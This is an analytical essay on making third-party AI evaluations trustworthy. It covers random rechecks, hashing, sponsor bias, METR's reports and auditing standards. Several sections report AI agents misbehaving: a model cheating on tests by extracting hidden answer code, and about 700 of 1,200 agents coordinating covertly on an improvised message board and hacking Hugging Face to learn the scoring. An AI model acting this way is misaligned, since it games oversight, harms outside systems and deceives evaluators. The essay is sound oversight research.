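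Once a company withdraws a model, nobody can rerun the tests. The group's contract should therefore require the company to keep the exact version available for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and the rechecker should start soon after the sample is drawn. After that period, outsiders have only the transcripts, which is a strong practical reason to have them signed.

Honest markers disagree too, which is why First Proof gave each solution to two or three referees. The tolerance for disagreement should be in the plan before the run, and it should come from a measurement. The group could have two outsiders mark the same trial answers separately and see how often they differ. Suppose they differ on 5 per cent of answers. An honest group should then expect about three disagreements in 60 rechecks, and would see seven or more only 3 per cent of the time. Allowing for this makes cheating much harder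 to detect:

| What counts as a failed recheck of 60 | Chance that an honest group fails | Chance of catching 20 altered marks |
|---|---|---|
| Any mismatch, when marking needs no judgement | 0% | 96% |
| Seven disagreements of any kind | 3% | 37% |
| Five disagreements in the group's favour | 2% | 46% |
| Four disagreements in the group's favour | 6% | 67% |

The last two rows assume that honest disagreements favour the group as often as they count against it. Counting only the disagreements that favour the group helps because a cheat's changes all favour it. Questions that leave little to judgement help more, as do marking rules so precise that two strangers nearly always agree.

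Dangerous material needs a rechecker with the right clearance. The draw can still be public, so everybody knows which 60 files the rechecker should have received. The rechecker can then publish, for each file number, whether the hash matched and whether the mark was right. The same arrangement keeps ordinary questions secret so that they can be reused. *Commit-Reveal Use Cases* describes a hypothetical exam board with a pool of 20,000 questions, which could reveal 1,000 at a time without much harm. But a group with 400 questions that published 60 after every run would have none left after seven runs.

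In the example with 20 altered marks, a random sample of 60 files would include three altered files on average, and the group might claim to have lost those three. A missing file should therefore count as a mismatch, just like a sealed question that the group can't open.

### What a mismatch proves

If a file doesn't match its hash, somebody has changed or replaced it since the commitment, or the group has kept its records badly. The acceptable number of such mismatches should be zero. If the answer key gives 391 and the group marked 401 as correct, the mark is wrong, but a tired marker could have made the mistake. Neither kind of mismatch is enough to establish a motive.

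Even one wrong mark in the sample matters, because the draw was random and one error in 60 files suggests about seven in all 400. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) concludes that if voting machines had a perfect paper trail, even a single discrepancy would call the outcome into question and justify examining all the paper. The same rule suits a test with an exact answer key, where the rechecker would go through all 400 files after finding one wrong mark in the sample. Where marking takes judgement, that rule would send nearly every honest evaluation to a full recheck, so the group needs a tolerance like those in the table.

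A report of a failed rerun resembles a voter's complaint about a misprinted ballot. The voter may be right, but officials can't act on her word alone because she could be mistaken or lying. Appel and Stark therefore want voting systems to be *contestable*, meaning that if a software error changes the outcome, the system can always produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. A signed transcript would give a rechecker such evidence. Without one, anyone judging a disputed rerun has only the rechecker's word against the group's.

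### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Random rechecks may also deter cheating. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this, along with several other changes, in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit by an outside firm that they chose and paid. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the required measurements cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

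Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under a new system for two years, 2009 and 2010.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks | Hardly any | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

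Staff from independent engineering colleges did the rechecks by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Pollution varies from day to day, much as a model's answers vary between runs. The researchers therefore based the bonus on the average gap between an auditor's readings and the rechecks, so one odd reading didn't cost an auditor the bonus.

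Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants audited under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, but in the rechecks 59 per cent were over it. The invented readings clustered just below the limit, with 73 per cent of the auditors' figures between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

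The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent but didn't end them. Auditors working under it still reported 39 per cent of their particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the rechecks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come merely from attracting more honest firms.

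About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system than in those under the ordinary one. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of the regulator's harshest penalties because it kept them for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few very dirty plants under the ordinary system account for part of the difference, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

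Every plant under the new system got an auditor it hadn't chosen and didn't pay, and every one of those auditors faced rechecks. The experiment can therefore show that independence and rechecks worked in combination, but not how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues say so, and explain that they had too few plants to test each part separately. They also doubt that every part would work alone. They argue that if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, and rechecks would be only a weak restraint. That argument is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it.

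When the new system began paying auditors for accuracy in its second year, the pollution they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to reports under the ordinary system. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the pay made auditors more accurate. The timing is consistent with that, but the researchers also showed auditors their first-year accuracy scores and reassigned the plants they audited, so those changes may explain part of the increase.

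The other hint bears directly on evaluators who depend on the companies they test. After a recent recheck at one client's plant, auditors became more accurate at plants under the ordinary system, where the plant still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues suggest these auditors had realised that rechecks could happen there too. If so, rechecks can improve reporting even without independence. Duflo and colleagues call the evidence tentative, and nobody had randomly assigned those rechecks to test this effect.

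To separate the two causes, researchers would need four groups: one with only independent auditors, one with only rechecks, one with both and one with neither. Gujarat had only the last two. The group of six takes a company's money and opens its work to random rechecks, so it would belong to the group with only rechecks, which Gujarat lacked.

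## What money, access and publication rights control

If a rechecker confirms every mark, readers know what the model scored on the evaluator's test, but not whether the evaluator tested for the right danger, gave the model a fair chance to show what it could do, or dropped a harsh sentence from its report to stay on good terms with the company. The evaluator makes some of these choices before there is anything to hash and others after it has sealed the last file, so it can bias any of them without altering a record.

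### How hard the evaluator tried

In November 2025 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR sums up a model's ability as a time horizon. It estimates how long people need for each of 170 software tasks, then works out the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Its main estimate for this model was 2 hours 42 minutes, but other choices gave other answers:

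| How METR ran or scored the test | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's own scaffold | 2 h 42 min |
| The same, without seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| The same, counting successes by cheating | 3 h 50 min |
| OpenAI's Codex scaffold | Under 1 h |

A scaffold is the program around a model that passes on its instructions, runs its commands and manages its memory. The first three figures lie within the main estimate's margin of error, which runs from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and the Codex figure lies below it. METR calls the Codex comparison preliminary because it couldn't run Codex on exactly the same tasks, and it suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different kind of work.

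The gap is still large compared with the two trends METR uses, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months or every four. Going from one hour to 2 hours 42 minutes would take about ten months on the slower trend and nearly six on the faster one, so the choice of scaffold mattered at least as much as about half a year of progress.

METR tried Codex to make sure it wasn't underestimating the model. An evaluator who wanted a low score could have used only Codex and defended the choice by saying it was the developer's own tool.

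### A sealed test that still misleads

Suppose the company wants to say that its model can't break into computer systems. The group of six writes 200 break-in tasks, gives the model a basic scaffold and allows one attempt at each task. The group registers the plan, seals the tasks, runs the model in an enclave, logs the run and gives a random sample to a rechecker. All the hashes match, the marking is correct, and the group reports that the model succeeded on four tasks, a score of 2 per cent.

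An attacker would not stop after one attempt. If the model has a 2 per cent chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − 0.98<sup>k</sup>.

The chance of at least one success is 18 per cent in ten tries and 87 per cent in a hundred. Some tasks will be nearly impossible and others easy, so the real figures would be lower. Somebody breaking into a computer can usually tell which try worked, so the hundred-try figure is more relevant to a worried reader. Better tools would raise it further.

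The published plan states that the model had one attempt, and a specialist might object to that, but most readers can't judge whether a given scaffold is a serious effort. The group could help them by reporting scores at several levels of effort. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found that the score improved only modestly beyond 5 million. This is decent evidence that a bigger budget wouldn't have changed the score much, but it is no evidence about what a better scaffold would have done. To test that, an outsider would need the same model, a fixed budget and permission to try to beat the group's score. If the model is unreleased, the company decides whether anyone gets that chance.

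The company may also know ways to improve a model's performance that the evaluator doesn't. When METR asked about this, OpenAI assured it that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR relied on several other assurances, including that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR published a summary of the assurances and stated that it had not independently verified them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the first such checklist, for GPT-5, as having increased METR's confidence that the measurements weren't misleading. That seems reasonable if the company is honest, but a company that wanted to mislead an evaluator would give the same answers.

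### Three readings of one test

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June (METR, 2026), shows how much a result can depend on judgement after a run. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual method, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

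If METR had preregistered its usual method, the plan would have settled which number to put in the headline but would not have made that number meaningful. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and it deserves credit for printing them all, since a less careful evaluator could have printed only 11.3. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores to conclude that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. It also judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores, so the conclusion that mattered most to the company rested partly on its own data.

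METR also had to decide how to interpret the cheating. It found the model's open misbehaviour reassuring because OpenAI had detected it and told METR about it, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse. Another evaluator could have found the same facts alarming, and METR could not have used a seal or log to choose between the two readings. The reassurance looks weaker now that OpenAI has disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, though it is unclear how much of this OpenAI knew when METR was writing.

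### What METR agrees with the companies

METR is about as financially independent as an evaluator of unreleased models can be. Most of its income comes from donations, and it accepts none from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones. It takes no payment for its evaluations, though it uses large amounts of free model access. It still needs the companies' cooperation. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports, twelve of them done in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights.

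The terms of three recent projects differed considerably:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Four-company risk report, May 2026 | OpenAI incident, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company approval of the public report | Required | Not required | Not required, apart from redactions |
| What a company could hold back | Conclusions that depended on non-public information | Its non-public information, or its whole participation | Non-public information, but not the broad scope and terms |
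| Changes METR says it made after company comments | None to conclusions or tone | Minor edits and additions | Corrections, and edits to emphasis and tone |

In the first case, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block some conclusions about risk, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. Reviews of this kind may be harmless in practice. When someone asked what an earlier report on GPT-5 had left out, Sato, of METR's technical staff, listed details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Sato wrote that none of it had affected the conclusions. Readers can't confirm that without seeing the missing text, but having the list is much better than not being told what was left out.

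The second project covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, no company could veto the public report, which METR rightly counts as an improvement. But each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. A fifth company could therefore have joined, disliked what METR found and left without readers knowing, though nothing suggests that one did.

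METR is unusually frank that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the project and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to resist. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A cautious editor might have cut the weak claims even without this dependence, but comparisons would have been useful to customers and governments, and METR had the information to make some.

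An evaluator can publish serious criticism of a company and keep its access, as METR did with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. Anthropic worked with METR again on an evaluation published in September, and a month later gave METR's staff access much like an employee's. This is only one company's response to one critical review.

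### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate on its premises. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had communicated on an improvised message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

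METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as what the agents did and whether they tried to conceal it. OpenAI had requested the question of whether the nature of the hacking test contributed to the misbehaviour. That question is fair, and the test did contain many impossible tasks, but answering it also means putting part of the blame on the test.

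The agreement left out several questions that outsiders would probably have asked. METR did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how far the security breach extended or how well OpenAI had investigated it. The agreement also excluded agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, after 13 July. The day before the agreement, METR had published a general outline of such investigations that included questions about wider patterns and training, but it could not insist on them.

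Within those limits, METR pressed for better evidence and got it. The plan had been for two days on site, but after METR noted in its second draft that its records were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back for a third visit. OpenAI had found the first set of about 285 agent transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. For the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, that matched a simple search for use of the message board. METR then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. This random recheck tested the company rather than the evaluator, and it made the missing transcripts much less worrying.

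METR also couldn't question the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The transcripts were too long to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on that same model. METR found cases where its analysis described plainly malicious acts too charitably. With six months instead of six days, METR could have read more of the transcripts itself.

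OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. The report therefore opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. This is some evidence that there was no serious dispute over a redaction, since one would have forced METR to qualify the statement. But METR decides what counts as important. It also says it was aware that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive claims, but if it softened a sentence before anyone outside saw the draft, comparing that draft with the published report would not reveal the change.

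### The dismissals at OpenAI

About five weeks after METR published its findings, it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its rules on handling information, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company didn't publish the details or link the dismissals to METR or the incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

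The three gave a different account in a joint letter and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to the press.

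Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not identified the information or the rules involved, and Korbak's account of his dismissal is based on a conversation. Both sides could be partly right if Korbak broke a rule while doing a job that required him to talk to METR. A company has to be able to enforce confidentiality, and METR itself says that developers need to share technical details without having them passed on.

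The case matters for evaluators whichever account is correct. METR's team had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so it had to request data, and it learned how the data had been assembled by talking to nine OpenAI researchers. Employees who don't know why Korbak lost his job may answer the next evaluator more cautiously. The letter reported that staff were already afraid to speak up, and it raised the concern that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending or narrowing METR's work. The evaluator's records would then be intact but contain less information.

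### Sponsors and drug trials

AI evaluation is too young to show how much sponsorship changes results on average, but medicine has better data. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. For example, if half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64 per cent of the sponsored ones would.

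The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard measures of quality, but sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. This gives some support to the argument that companies have the money to run better trials. But better blinding usually makes a treatment look less effective, so it can't explain the extra favourable results. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less well with their own results. A sponsor could still argue that the results are more favourable because companies pay for trials only when a drug already looks promising.

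The first reply is harder to dismiss, because the review compared existing studies whose sponsors had not been assigned at random, but it fails in one well-known case. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) examined head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotic drugs. The overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug in 90 per cent of the manufacturer-sponsored trials. One drug beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first, depending on who was paying. The drugs can't all have been better than one another. The researchers pointed to choices such as the doses and the kinds of patient admitted, which a company can make openly and record in a plan. Giving a rival's drug at an unsuitable dose is like testing a model with a poor scaffold.

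Registration doesn't seem to have removed the difference in reported outcomes between industry-funded and government-funded drug trials. Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl (2010) followed 546 drug trials listed on ClinicalTrials.gov. Among those with published results, 85 per cent of the industry-funded trials reported a positive outcome, compared with 50 per cent of the government-funded ones. The trials tested different questions, and some researchers may have registered late, so the gap doesn't measure bias alone.

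Industry co-funding made no difference in the heart trials described earlier, but a public institute had funded all of them, so companies were never the only sponsor. That would fit the idea that control over the design matters more than the presence of company money, though neither study tested it.

### What the standards ask for

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on the company's statements and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and a baseline for the most advanced AI. They propose AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. It requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. They consider the top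 two levels infeasible for now. At AAL-4, the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

A label like this would help readers of METR's reports, because a table of unverified assurances and an investigation with seven agreed questions would both have to carry a modest grade. The levels mostly describe access and verification. Independence is a separate requirement in the same proposal, which includes standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. Auditors would also choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. (Three of the paper's many authors were at METR, so evaluators had a hand in designing the scale that would grade them.)

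AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Its checklist makes arrangements easier to compare, although Bak-Coleman criticised its narrow question about staff ties.

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They may skip this testing only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Because so few evaluators are available, the second exception could apply often.

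The code defines independence partly as having no financial or operational dependence on the company. It is unclear how this applies to an evaluator that received $400,000 of computing for free and couldn't have done the work without it. Signatories also promise not to retaliate over findings published by evaluators who study a model once it is on the market, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. Signatories may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. A rule like that would be more useful to the group of six than another hash, because it limits what the company can do to them.

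### Who pays and who chooses

Two reforms are meant to reduce a company's control over its evaluators. Under pooled funding, companies pay into a common fund, which pays evaluators regardless of their findings. Under third-party assignment, an outside body decides which evaluator tests which company. Duflo and colleagues combined the two in Gujarat, so their experiment can't show which had the larger effect.

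Pooled funding alone still lets a company pick the most lenient evaluator, as Duflo and colleagues warned. Assigning evaluators alone prevents that, but a company that still negotiates the fee can offer too little for a serious effort. Pooled funding would be a big change for the group of six, which one company funds. It would change little for METR, which already takes no payment and still weighs how its reports will affect its future access. METR would gain more from assignment backed by a right of entry, because its return would no longer depend on a company's goodwill.

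Financial auditing offers a partial model. In 2002 the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, funded by a compulsory fee on listed companies, to inspect those companies' auditors. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the fee protects the board's independence but not the auditors'. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI and urge research into other ways of paying evaluators. Assigning evaluators to AI companies would also require someone with the power to make a company admit an evaluator it hadn't chosen, and enough competent evaluators to assign.

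### What independence doesn't supply

An independent evaluator can also be wrong. METR's investigators at first thought PHASEONE, a name in the agents' messages, referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent. One of their AI assistants left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and they didn't notice for some time. METR had good access by current standards. An outsider without access would not have seen GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, or the version OpenAI supplied without the usual safeguards. A badly equipped evaluator who reports that a model is harmless may mislead the public as much as a compromised one.

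Published commitments can also help an evaluator under pressure, though they can't remove the pressure. Before starting, the group of six could make a public entry naming the company, the risk the group will test for, and the date by which it will publish either a report or the reason there isn't one. If the company later blocks publication, readers will see that the date was missed. Under METR's four-company terms, such an entry would have made silent withdrawal impossible. The contract has to permit the entry, and if the company refuses, the group learns something useful before the work begins.

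The group could do the same for edits by hashing its full draft with a nonce and having the hash timestamped before sending the draft to the company for review. A regulator or court with the right to read the draft could later compare it with the published version and see every change. The group might then find it easier to refuse a request to soften a finding, since it could point out that the original was on record. But it would have to write the harsh version first, and an evaluator worried about losing access next year may never do so.
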